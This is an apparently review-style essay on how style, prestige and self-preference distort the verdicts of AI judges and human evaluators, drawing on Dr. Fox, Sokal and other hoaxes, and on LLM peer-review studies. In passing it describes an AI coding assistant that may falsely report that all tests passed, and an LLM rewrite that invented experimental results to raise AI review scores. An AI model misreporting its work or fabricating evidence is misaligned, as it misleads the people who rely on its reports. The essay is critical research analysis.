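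Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that perplexity explains why AI judges favor their own writing. They used a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person had chosen between two models' answers, and had eight of the models judge the answers too. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest self-preference among the eight.

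The researchers then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. They could do this for only six of the judges, because OpenAI's two models didn't provide the necessary probabilities. Most of the six chose the less surprising answer more often, and four did so more strongly than people did. Those four favored predictable answers to a similar degree whether or not they had written them. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges prefer familiar text, and favor their own writing because it is the most familiar to them.

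Their data don't fully support this explanation. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, but its perplexity is unknown. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, found its own answers more predictable and favored predictable text more than people did. Under this explanation, it should have favored its own answers, but it slightly undervalued them. The researchers also didn't alter the perplexity of any answer, so the judges could have been responding to other features that predictable answers may share, such as a more conventional style.

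*Fairness or Fluency?* later found that perplexity explained only a small part of judges' preferences. It examined M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained specifically as a judge, on pairs of answers, one in English and one in Chinese. The correlation between preference and perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity accounted for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge still leaned towards English.

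### Self-preference in newer models

A judge may prefer its own answers with good reason, if they are better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often each of 12 judges marked failed requirements as met, then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is equally lenient with all answers.

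On programming problems, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio was high partly because it made few mistakes about other models' code. On simple writing instructions, the ratio was reliably above 1 for only two of the 12 judges, neither from OpenAI or Anthropic.

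These ratios may reflect shared mistakes more than a preference for familiar style. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem when writing a program, it may misinterpret it the same way when judging the program and miss the error. Pombal and colleagues control for problem difficulty, but one model can still misinterpret a problem that is easy for most others. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have another model rewrite GPT-5's faulty programs in a different style while keeping the errors. If GPT-5 still missed the errors, style would not be the cause.

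Self-preference also depends on the task and the model. On medical conversations, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and overestimated its own score by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.93, which isn't reliably different from 1, and Llama 4 Maverick was harder on itself than on unrelated models (0.71). The panel included the latter two models, which would tend to hide any bias they had. In a comparison without GPT-5 and the Claude models, self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they checked one answer against a list.

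### Where the comparison with fluency breaks down

The experiments with colored print made statements easier for people to read without changing the words. Perplexity depends on the words, so changing it nearly always changes something else about the text. Perplexity is also a calculated value, so a low score doesn't show that a model experiences any ease in reading the text. Nor does a correlation between perplexity and preference show that the judge uses predictability as a sign of quality.

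Heilig's results are also hard to explain if judges simply prefer low perplexity. The far-fetched lines that GPT models rated highly look like extremely improbable sequences of words, so the models should have favored his plain version. Heilig asked about literary quality, and perhaps judges reward surprising prose in literature but predictable prose in ordinary answers. Or the models may assign these lines a higher probability than a human reader would expect, which would make sense if they had been trained to write that way. Measuring the perplexity of Heilig's passages would help decide between these explanations.

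Ease of reading doesn't fully explain people's judgments either, since irrelevant equations and neuroscience can impress them. A human or AI judge might generally like smooth prose and still take an obscure term as a sign of expertise.

### Predicting verdicts on mathematics from wording

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, tested how much AI judges' verdicts depend on wording when the answers have a definite solution. The judges read two worked solutions to a mathematics problem and decided whether both, only one or neither was correct. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of four of the judges without doing any mathematics. One kind of classifier used only the words in the solutions, and the other used only sequences of grammatical categories, such as noun and verb. The classifiers correctly predicted about 70% to 75%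 of the verdicts.

The paper suggests that the judges reached their verdicts largely independently of the reasoning. But they answered "both correct" 50% to 55% of the time, so a program that always guessed this would be right about half the time. Wording improved the predictions by roughly 20 percentage points over that baseline.

Some of that improvement could come from judges that judged the solutions well. Easy problems tend to produce short, tidy solutions, and both solutions being compared are usually correct. A classifier can learn that tidy solutions go with the verdict "both correct" even if the judge checked every step. Wording can also reveal which model wrote a solution, and stronger models are right more often. Style and quality are correlated in these data, so predicting a verdict from style doesn't show that style caused it.

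Llama 3.1 70B also judged pairs in which exactly one solution was correct. It picked the correct one 94.6% of the time when that solution came from the fairly strong Qwen 2.5 14B and the wrong one came from the much weaker Gemma 2 2B. But in 62 judgments on competition problems where Gemma's solution was correct and Llama's own was wrong, Llama picked the correct one only 14.5% of the time. Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models mislead the judges by expressing their answers more convincingly.

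Shared mistakes could again produce the same pattern. If a strong model gets a problem wrong and a weak one gets it right, the problem probably invites a particular mistake, and a judge about as capable as the strong model may make it too. In a controlled test, researchers could rewrite the weak model's correct solution in the strong model's style and check whether the judge changes its verdict.

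These judges are also several generations old. GPT-5's 97% accuracy on programming tests suggests that newer judges rely much more on substance when an answer can be checked, although checking code against a single test differs from comparing two mathematical solutions.

### Whether judges' stated reasons explain their verdicts

AI judges often give reasons for their verdicts, and people may read those reasons to decide whether to trust the verdict. Haverals and Martin found that changing only the author labels could reverse the reasons. One passage imitated a Cockney accent. With correct labels, models chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39, and some praised the human version for its thorough phonetic spelling. With the labels swapped, they chose GPT-4's version 35 times out of 39, and Claude Sonnet 4 called the human version "nearly incomprehensible".

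Another exercise had a rule that anyone can check, which was to avoid the letter "e". The human version followed it, but GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written. GPT-4o Mini justified its choice by praising the text for "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative", which was false. People chose GPT-4's version less often when it was labelled as human-written, 18% of the time compared with 39%, but with only about 30 people in each group, this difference could be chance.

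Tapwal and colleagues found a similar problem when judges compared two summaries that said the same thing. With the basic prompt and no labels, the judges almost never called a tie, so they had to give reasons for preferring one summary. When the researchers padded one summary, 30% to 55% of the explanations contained language that matched the change, such as praise for detail. When they made one more assertive, 48% to 67% did. The judges may have been describing length as detail and confidence as precision. But judges often praise detail and precision anyway, so these figures mean little without the rate for unaltered summaries.

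The same study reports that judges' explanations changed greatly when the labels were misleading, even if the verdict stayed the same, by an average of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are hard to interpret, because under the paper's formula any value above 0.5 means that the two explanations pointed in opposing directions, which is implausible for two accounts of the same verdict on the same texts.

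Asking an AI judge to score each criterion separately doesn't guarantee clearer reasons for its scores. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, review evidence that AI judges often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, and use their own interpretations of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. For example, a judge might give a response a low score for relevance because the prose is poor.

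Changing only the style of an answer is a better test of what influenced a judge than the judge's own explanation. If a judge gives accuracy as the reason for its choice, researchers can remove the formatting, keep every fact, and ask again. This is easier with a model than with a person because a new session contains no record of the model's first verdict, so the model can't adjust its second verdict to match.

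## The Dr. Fox lecture and the Sokal hoax

Some researchers and hoaxers have tested expert audiences with whole lectures and articles that were deliberately senseless. These tests are closer to real judging than rating random sentences is, because the audience has a professional reason to care whether the material is good. But a hoax usually combines several influences, such as a lively speaker, impressive credentials and technical vocabulary, so its success doesn't show which of them worked.

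### The 1973 lecture

Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly wanted to know whether a lecture with no meaningful content could leave experienced educators satisfied that they had learned something. They hired a distinguished-looking actor and presented him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. His subject was "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to law professor Deborah Merritt's *Bias, the Brain, and Student Evaluations of Teaching*, the researchers coached him to use double talk, invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions, and deliver them with warmth and humor. He had an hour for the talk and half an hour for discussion.

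Three audiences, 55 people in all, heard the lecture. Eleven people attended in person at a conference on teacher training. A group of 11 mental health educators and a graduate class of 33 educators and administrators watched it on video. Nobody recognized the lecture as nonsense. All ten people who filled in the questionnaire after the live talk said it had stimulated their thinking, and nine said that Fox had organized it well. One person in the video audiences claimed to have read Fox's publications.

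These results are less damning than they look. The questionnaire asked whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject, gave enough examples and presented his material in an interesting way. A commenter on the forum post *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* points out that an honest listener could answer yes to most of these questions even if the lecture made no sense. Over 90% of the audience said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, but David Walker notes that nobody asked them whether they had understood it.

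Some of the written comments suggest that they hadn't. One listener found the presentation "too intellectual". Another complained that Fox left out "the last few phrases which I believe would have tied together his ideas". This listener noticed that the ideas didn't connect but assumed that Fox knew how they fit together, much as Cruz and Lombrozo's readers assumed that a technical term filled the gap in a circular explanation.

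The experiment also had no control group. The researchers didn't have the actor give a sensible lecture, or the same nonsense in a dull voice, so we can't tell from the favorable answers how much his manner contributed. Audiences may be polite to almost any speaker. If a sound lecture on game theory would have received the same answers, the questionnaire couldn't distinguish good lectures from bad ones. If the sound lecture would have received much better answers, the audience noticed more than the results suggest.

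### Varying delivery and content separately

Ware soon ran a better experiment with Reed Williams, reported in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974). The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. He delivered versions with 26, 14 and 4 substantive points, each once in a lively, friendly way and once flatly. Circular discussion, unrelated stories and promises of what the lecture would cover replaced the missing points. Each of 207 students watched one lecture with no introduction of the speaker, then rated it on 18 items and took a 26-question test.

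| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Lively delivery raised the ratings at every level of content, which looks like response bias. It also weakened discrimination between those levels. Cutting the lecture from 26 points to 4 lowered the rating by 14.3 when the delivery was flat but by only 4.1 when it was lively. The smaller drop could easily be due to chance, but with about 35 students per group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of that size.

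Ware and Williams reasonably conclude that ratings of a lively lecturer don't reflect how much the lecture covers, but the ratings did follow how much the students learned. Across the six groups, average ratings and average test scores correlate at about 0.87, mainly because lively delivery raised both. Students who saw the lively lecture covering 4 points did exactly as well on the test as those who saw the flat one covering 26. Perhaps they paid more attention or, as Ware and Williams suggest, tried harder on the test.

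Later work gives stronger evidence that an expressive style raises ratings than that it improves learning. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes a follow-up by Williams and Ware in which ratings of a highly expressive lecturer again did not reflect content or achievement. A 1982 meta-analysis cited by Merritt found that an entertaining style raised ratings by about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, whereas extra content had a much smaller and less consistent effect. But expressive teaching doesn't always help people learn, as a more recent study reports in *Instructors’ expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners’ prior knowledge is low*.

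A teacher's manner can also affect ratings of things unrelated to it. The psychologist Stephen Ceci took a short workshop with a media consultant and then taught his usual course with more hand gestures and a more varied pitch. Merritt reports that Ceci kept the syllabus, lecture content and exams the same. Ceci's overall rating rose from 3.08 to 3.92 out of 5, and the textbook's rating rose from 2.06 to 2.98. The two groups of students took the course in different semesters and may have differed in other ways, but that would not easily explain why one group rated the same textbook so much higher.

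Researchers dispute how far this undermines ordinary teaching evaluations. Herbert Marsh, who developed a widely studied evaluation form, concludes that average ratings from a whole class are relatively valid and that most suspected biases have little effect on them. Both views could be right. Ware and Williams deliberately separated a lecture's liveliness from its quality, but in real courses lively teachers may also tend to be well prepared, and then liveliness is a useful sign of quality.

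### Whether audiences think they have learned

The original researchers called their result an illusion of having learned, but they never asked anyone about learning. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several groups of students and added a question about learning. *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1973 study.

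The students liked Fox too. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* that the researchers replaced the yes-or-no answers with six-point scales, cut the introduction that called Fox a world expert, and reworded the questions negatively in case people were just inclined to agree. They also warned some students about that inclination and showed the video to graduate students who had studied game theory. The ratings stayed favorable in every variation. But when the researchers asked whether the students had learned anything, almost all said no.

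This result is strong evidence that an entertaining speaker doesn't necessarily convince people that nonsense is informative. It can't show what the 1973 audiences believed, because they were professionals listening to a supposed authority, while the students were watching a recording about four decades old. The new question may also have made the students think about the content for the first time. If so, someone who gives only an overall rating might never notice that a lecture, or an AI system's answer, was empty.

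*Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, by Shana Carpenter and three colleagues (2013), found that people overestimate their learning when a fluent lecture has real content. The researchers made two short videos of an instructor explaining the same scientific concept. In one she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke without notes, and in the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Viewers of the fluent version expected to remember more, but when tested they didn't remember reliably more than the other viewers.

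Carpenter's viewers knew they had heard an explanation and had to estimate how much of it they would remember, so they could mistake its smoothness for their own understanding. Fox's lecture had hardly anything to remember. People may be able to recognize when they have learned nothing and still be poor at judging how much they have learned. Carpenter's experiment is the closer comparison for rating AI answers, because most answers have some content.

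### Prestige and hard prose in journals

Fox was enjoyable to listen to, but the marketing scholar J. Scott Armstrong used his name for a different idea, that readers who can't understand a paper from a respectable source may justify the time they spent on it by deciding that it must be very advanced. Armstrong tested this first on ten management journals, in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980). He asked 20 academics to rank or rate the journals' prestige and compared the results with a readability score based on word and sentence length. Journals that were harder to read tended to have more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67.

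That correlation depends heavily on *Administrative Science Quarterly*, which had the most prestige and the hardest prose, and *Supervisory Management*, which had the least prestige and the easiest prose. Without these two journals, the correlation falls to about 0.21, though dropping the extremes tends to weaken any correlation. The two probably also had different readers, and a research journal will usually have more academic prestige than a magazine for supervisors, regardless of how either is written.

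Armstrong therefore ran a second test in which he tried to hold the content constant. He took the conclusions of four published papers and rewrote them to be easier to read, and wrote harder versions of two. He measured difficulty with the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

G = 0.4 × (S + W)

Here S is the average number of words per sentence and W is the percentage of words with three or more syllables. Thirty-two management academics, most of whom had reviewed papers for journals, rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7 without knowing where the passages came from.

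| Source of passage | Easier | Original | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cort and Dominguez | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Armstrong | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Kotler and Connor | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Parkan and Warren | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

The easier versions scored lower in all four cases, but the harder versions scored slightly lower than the originals too. Armstrong concludes that "Faculty are impressed by less readable articles", but the table shows only that they gave lower ratings to unusually simple ones. His easy passages were much easier to read than even the easiest of the journals. He also simplified them partly by cutting adverbs and adjectives, some of which could have been qualifications that a careful researcher would include, so the content may not have been quite constant.

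In Oppenheimer's later experiments, by contrast, simpler words made readers think better of the author. His readers were students, whereas Armstrong's were academics judging work in their own field, who may expect research to sound a certain way. An AI answer written in a field's usual style might benefit from that expectation, but Armstrong's results give no reason to think that making it even harder to read would help.

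### Sokal's article in *Social Text*

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal tricked the editors of *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal, into publishing an article about his own subject. "Transgressing the Boundaries: Towards a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" appeared in a special issue on disputes about the authority of science. The article asserts that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct and that quantum gravity supports progressive politics, but gives no real argument for either claim. It includes more than a hundred notes and many genuine quotations in which well-known theorists write about mathematics and physics.

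Sokal revealed the hoax almost immediately, in the magazine *Lingua Franca*. He said he had wanted to see whether a leading journal would publish nonsense that sounded good and flattered the editors' ideological preconceptions.

Two of the editors, Bruce Robbins and Andrew Ross, replied that they had found the article "a little hokey" from the start. The journal didn't use outside reviewers at the time, and the editors hadn't consulted a physicist. They had asked Sokal to cut much of the philosophy and most of the notes, but he had resisted. They printed it anyway because they took it for a scientist's sincere attempt to engage with their field. They added that it would have seemed rather dated coming from a humanities scholar.

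If this account is accurate, the editors thought the article was weak and published it because of who had written it, not because the jargon convinced them it was profound. They had an obvious interest in saying so after the hoax was revealed, but their explanation is no more flattering than the alternative, since it means they printed claims about physics without checking them.

In *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, Sokal wrote that not much follows from the mere fact of publication. He thought it proved that the editors of one journal had neglected their duty, not that cultural studies is nonsense or that its standards are generally low. By his account, they published an article on quantum physics that they couldn't understand because it came from what Robbins called a "conveniently credentialed ally". That explanation doesn't separate the effect of the author's profession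 from the effect of his apparent politics. To separate them, somebody would have had to send similar articles under the name of a literary critic, or with the opposite political message.

### Stings with more submissions

For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), published in *Science*, the journalist John Bohannon submitted versions of a fake cancer study to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee. He invented the authors and their African institutions. The paper claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells more at higher doses, but its graph showed no such effect. By the time Bohannon's article appeared, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it.

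Bohannon's paper looked like dull, routine laboratory work rather than anything pseudo-profound, and any competent reviewer could have found the errors. Many journals apparently didn't look for them, since about 60% of the decisions came without any sign of peer review. A journal that earns a fee for each paper it accepts may not care whether the paper is sound. But about 70% of the journals that showed some sign of review also accepted it.

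Critics objected that Bohannon hadn't tested subscription journals and so couldn't show that open access was the problem. He also sent no sound paper for comparison, so he could show that many journals accepted a paper they should have rejected, but not whether they would have treated a good paper differently.

In 2017 and 2018, James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose wrote 20 hoax papers for journals in areas such as gender studies, which they called "grievance studies". According to Cole's *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, they hypothesized that extreme ideologies, rather than the pursuit of knowledge, motivate many disciplines. When the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the project, journals had accepted seven of the papers, six had failed, and seven were still in progress.

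The best known of the seven reported on sexual behavior among dogs in the parks of Portland, Oregon, using observations of nearly 10,000 dogs that the hoaxers had made up. Reviewers normally assume that researchers made the observations they report, so accepting this paper was partly a failure to suspect fraud. Reviewers in medicine or physics can miss fabricated data too. The hoaxers didn't send comparable fakes to journals in other fields, so they couldn't show that the fields they chose were worse. Portland State University, where Boghossian taught, found that he had broken its rules by experimenting on editors and reviewers without approval.

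In *"The Grievance Studies Affair" Project* (2021), Mikko Lagerspetz examined the project as if it were an experiment. Papers that claimed to have empirical data did better than those that didn't, and journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often their papers are cited, were more likely to reject the hoaxes. The hoaxers also revised their papers on reviewers' advice and got better at writing ones that journals would accept. Lagerspetz argues that this blurred the line between a hoax and a serious paper. A reviewer who helps fix a weak argument may have improved the paper rather than been fooled by it.

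### Which cues a written answer can carry

**Delivery** has the best experimental support, because both Ware and Williams, and Carpenter's team, varied it separately from other factors. A written answer has no voice or gestures, but it can be enthusiastic, friendly and funny. None of these experiments tested whether such qualities have the same effect in print as on video. A written description may be enough to influence ratings. In an experiment that Merritt cites, students read a note calling a guest lecturer either "rather warm" or "rather cold". After the same lecture, those who had read "warm" rated him as more intelligent and more knowledgeable.

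Fox's credentials evidently weren't necessary for his high ratings, since Peer and Babad's students liked him without the introduction. Sokal's probably mattered more at *Social Text*. An AI model has no credentials of its own, but it can cite prestigious journals and name experts who supposedly agree with it. A reader who doesn't check the citations may trust the answer more because the sources seem authoritative.

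**Jargon** is easy for a model to write, but neither Fox's lecture nor Sokal's article shows what jargon contributed, because neither was compared with a plain version. Armstrong's rewritten passages are the only direct test among these studies, and they changed the general difficulty of the prose rather than its technical terms. Cruz and Lombrozo's finding about circular explanations is still better evidence that jargon can help.

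Sokal's plan and the grievance studies project both relied on **agreement with the reader's views**, but neither varied it. Michael Mahoney (1977) did so in *Publication Prejudices* by sending 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described the same procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against papers whose results contradicted their own theoretical views. An AI model could appeal to this bias more precisely than Sokal did, because users often reveal their opinions in their questions, while Sokal had to guess what a group of editors would like.

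**Trust in good faith** differs from the other cues because better reading skills offer little protection. Reviewers of the dog-park paper could have asked for the original records, but they couldn't have known for certain from the prose alone that the observations had never taken place. The same problem arises when an AI coding assistant reports that it ran every test and that all passed. The report may be clear, modest and free of jargon, but the rater can find out whether it is true only by checking the log or rerunning the tests.

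## Flawed and meaningless documents given to machine graders

Someone testing a machine grader can submit a document, change it and submit it again, whereas Sokal could fool *Social Text* only once. Researchers have done this with essay-scoring software and with AI reviewers of scientific papers. Others have compared machine and expert verdicts on the same work, without trying to deceive anyone.

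### Meaningless essays and automated scorers

In 2014 Les Perelman, a critic of automated essay scoring, and three collaborators created the BABEL generator ("Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language"). The user enters three keywords, and the program builds an essay around them out of obscure words and sentences such as "Society will always foretell time". The Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses a program called e-rater to grade essays for the GRE, a graduate school admission test. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) recounts that Perelman showed e-rater consistently gave BABEL essays 5 or 6 points out of 6.

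Scorers of this kind measure features that usually accompany good writing. *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (2021) traces the approach to Project Essay Grade in the early 1960s. For that project, four raters assessed 276 school essays and defined measurable stand-ins for quality. E-rater measures features such as grammar and mechanics, and it checks content only by comparing an essay's words with those in other essays. A BABEL essay has the right keywords, rare vocabulary and few spelling mistakes, which probably explains its high marks.

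These stand-ins work reasonably well for human writers, because students who write correctly often argue well too. LLMs weaken that connection. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), e-rater tended to score LLM-written essays higher than human raters did. The study attributes this to the essays having almost flawless language but shallow ideas, a weakness only the human raters noticed. This is a more practical problem than BABEL, because students might really submit such essays.

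ETS researchers later built a filter that flags BABEL essays. It may stop people from using that generator, but recognizing one program's patterns doesn't help a scorer detect other meaningless essays.

Obscure words don't raise an essay's score with every scoring program. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) gave 15 BABEL essays to two neural-network scorers, SkipFlow and MANN, and traced how each word affected the result. MANN lowered the score for rare words like "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and raised it for common ones like "celebration". Even so, SkipFlow gave one of the essays 22 points out of 30, and MANN gave it 18. The phrase "house is both innumerable and consummate" raised the score, because neither program checks whether a sentence makes sense.

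Current LLMs work very differently from these programs, so the old marks don't predict how an LLM would grade a BABEL essay. The generator would help test this, since it can produce any number of new essays that no model has seen. A fair test would mix them with real essays on the same topics and have people grade both kinds under the usual time pressure.

### AI and human reviews of the same papers

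Scientific papers are harder to grade than school essays, and even experts disagree about them. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI models review 60 randomly chosen submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. They then compared these reviews with the conference's own.

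The AI reviewers were much more generous than the human reviewers, who gave an average of 4.3 out of 10. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.1. The models gave these scores despite a prompt to keep "incredibly high standards", so asking for strictness wasn't enough to remove the response bias.

Real conference reviews show a much smaller difference. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) found that when an AI-assisted and a human review of the same ICLR 2024 paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. Some reviewers who used AI may have chosen the score themselves and used it only to write the text.

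Generosity doesn't show whether the models can tell good papers from bad ones. Correlations between reviewers' scores are more informative here.

| Reviewers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 and a person | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a person | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

Baumann and colleagues describe the models' agreement with people as weak, but people agreed with each other just as weakly. The high agreement between the two models is more interesting. Suppose that people and models all respond to the same underlying quality, and that their errors are unrelated. The typical correlation between a person and a model should then be

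r(person, model) = √[r(person, person) × r(model, model)]

which is √(0.14 × 0.49), or about 0.26. GPT-5.1 reached that figure, but the two models together managed only 0.15. This suggests that the models agree partly because they reward something that human reviewers don't. It could be style, a shared misconception or a real merit that people overlook, and with only 60 papers the shortfall could also be chance.

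The models also wrote similar reviews. Baumann's team converted each review into a list of numbers representing its language and meaning, then measured how alike the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. In the sections on weaknesses and questions, two AI reviews of the same paper averaged about 0.84, compared with 0.66 for two human reviews. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would, and is more likely to miss whatever the first one missed. Part of the similarity comes from using a single prompt. Among the conference's real reviews, where people had presumably used many different prompts, AI-written reviews of different papers were only slightly more alike than other reviews (0.486 against 0.467).

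Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted one had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. For papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. But the decision-makers had read these reviews and may have trusted the human ones more, so the comparison can't show which scores were closer to the papers' true quality.

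### Raising the score by rewriting the paper

Baumann and colleagues then had an LLM rewrite each of the 60 papers to get a better score, without running any new experiments. They tested all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper.

The rise is small compared with the three-point gap between GPT-5.1's scores and human reviewers' scores, and it is less than a quarter of the distance between "marginally below the acceptance threshold" (4) and "marginally above" (6). It could still matter more than that gap in a competition, because generosity raises every paper's score, while rewriting helps only the authors who do it.

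The paper attributes the gain mainly to style, and its word counts partly support this. The rewriting model added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than it removed, and 45% more emphatic words, such as "robust". The extra hedging is surprising if AI judges penalize uncertainty, as some earlier research found. Perhaps the AI reviewers had criticized a paper for claiming too much, then rated it higher when the rewrite claimed less.

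The researchers closely examined five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point after rewriting. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one rewrite had added an experiment with invented accuracy figures, and another had added a theorem without a proof. A reviewer who gives extra credit for an invented experiment has believed false evidence, like the reviewers of the dog-park paper. But a reviewer could have noticed from the text that the proof was missing.

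Some edits may also have been real improvements, since the rewriting model had access to the AI reviewer's comments and may have addressed reasonable complaints about clarity. Baumann's team didn't ask people to score the rewritten papers, so nobody knows whether human reviewers would have raised their scores too. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers could remove any new claims from each rewrite, then have people and models score the original and the rewrite without knowing which is which.

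In *BadScientist* (2026), AI reviewers accepted some wholly fabricated papers, and they often raised concerns about a paper and recommended accepting it anyway.

### The invented disease bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students where LLMs get their information. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review) about it. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she attributed the preprints to a fictional researcher and university because she expected this to make the source look credible.

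She also left obvious clues for anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper states, "This entire paper is made up."

Chatbots soon repeated the claims. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", while Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers responded to direct questions about bixonimania, which imply that it exists, and others to questions about discolored eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested ordinary causes such as allergies. They mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and confirmed, when asked,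 that she had been spending time in front of a screen.

The chatbots failed to check a source, which is different from mistaking empty prose for depth. "Blue light causes a condition called bixonimania" is a clear but false statement. Nobody asked the chatbots to rate the preprints, and they may have picked up the name from the blog posts without processing the passages that showed the preprints were a joke. A developer could reduce this kind of error by having the model check whether the university exists or whether independent doctors have described the disease. These checks would not help with "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", which makes no factual claim to look up.

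The two failures can occur together when an AI judge grades an answer that supports a vague argument with an impressive but fake citation. A researcher could find out which one misled the judge by replacing the citation with a genuine one and leaving the argument vague, then keeping the fake citation and making the argument clear.

Some scientists also failed to check the source. They cited one of the fake preprints, evidently without reading it, in a peer-reviewed article that the journal retracted in 2026. Osmanovic Thunström thinks their article made the disease look more credible to LLMs because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it.

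### A legal exam with two sets of graders

Hoaxes use unusual documents, so they don't show how well a machine grades ordinary work. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, selects its members partly through an exam with a multiple-choice test and a written judgment on a fictional case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik take the exam under the same rules as human candidates. Both the official committee and an AI judge marked the models' answers.

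The models did reasonably well on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part. The AI judge's evaluations often diverged from the committee's, even though it had a reference answer for comparison, which should make grading much easier than assessing a text on its own. Such a comparison can miss problems found in the models' written work, including wrong citations of the law and weak arguments. For example, a judgment can closely resemble the reference answer but rest on the wrong article of a statute.

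Karp and colleagues add that a legal grader has to be right every time, whereas in many other uses an AI judge need only be right on average. Their study covers only three models and one sitting of the exam, which is too little to measure how often the judge is wrong. If a second committee had marked the same answers, it would be clear how much of the disagreement is normal among experts.

### Choosing between research proposals

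Research plans, unlike the legal exam, have no reference answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

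Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time, or 83% by a stricter method that covers only 50 of the pairs.

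The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the lowest score was 41%. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points, so even Fable 5 was only just better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

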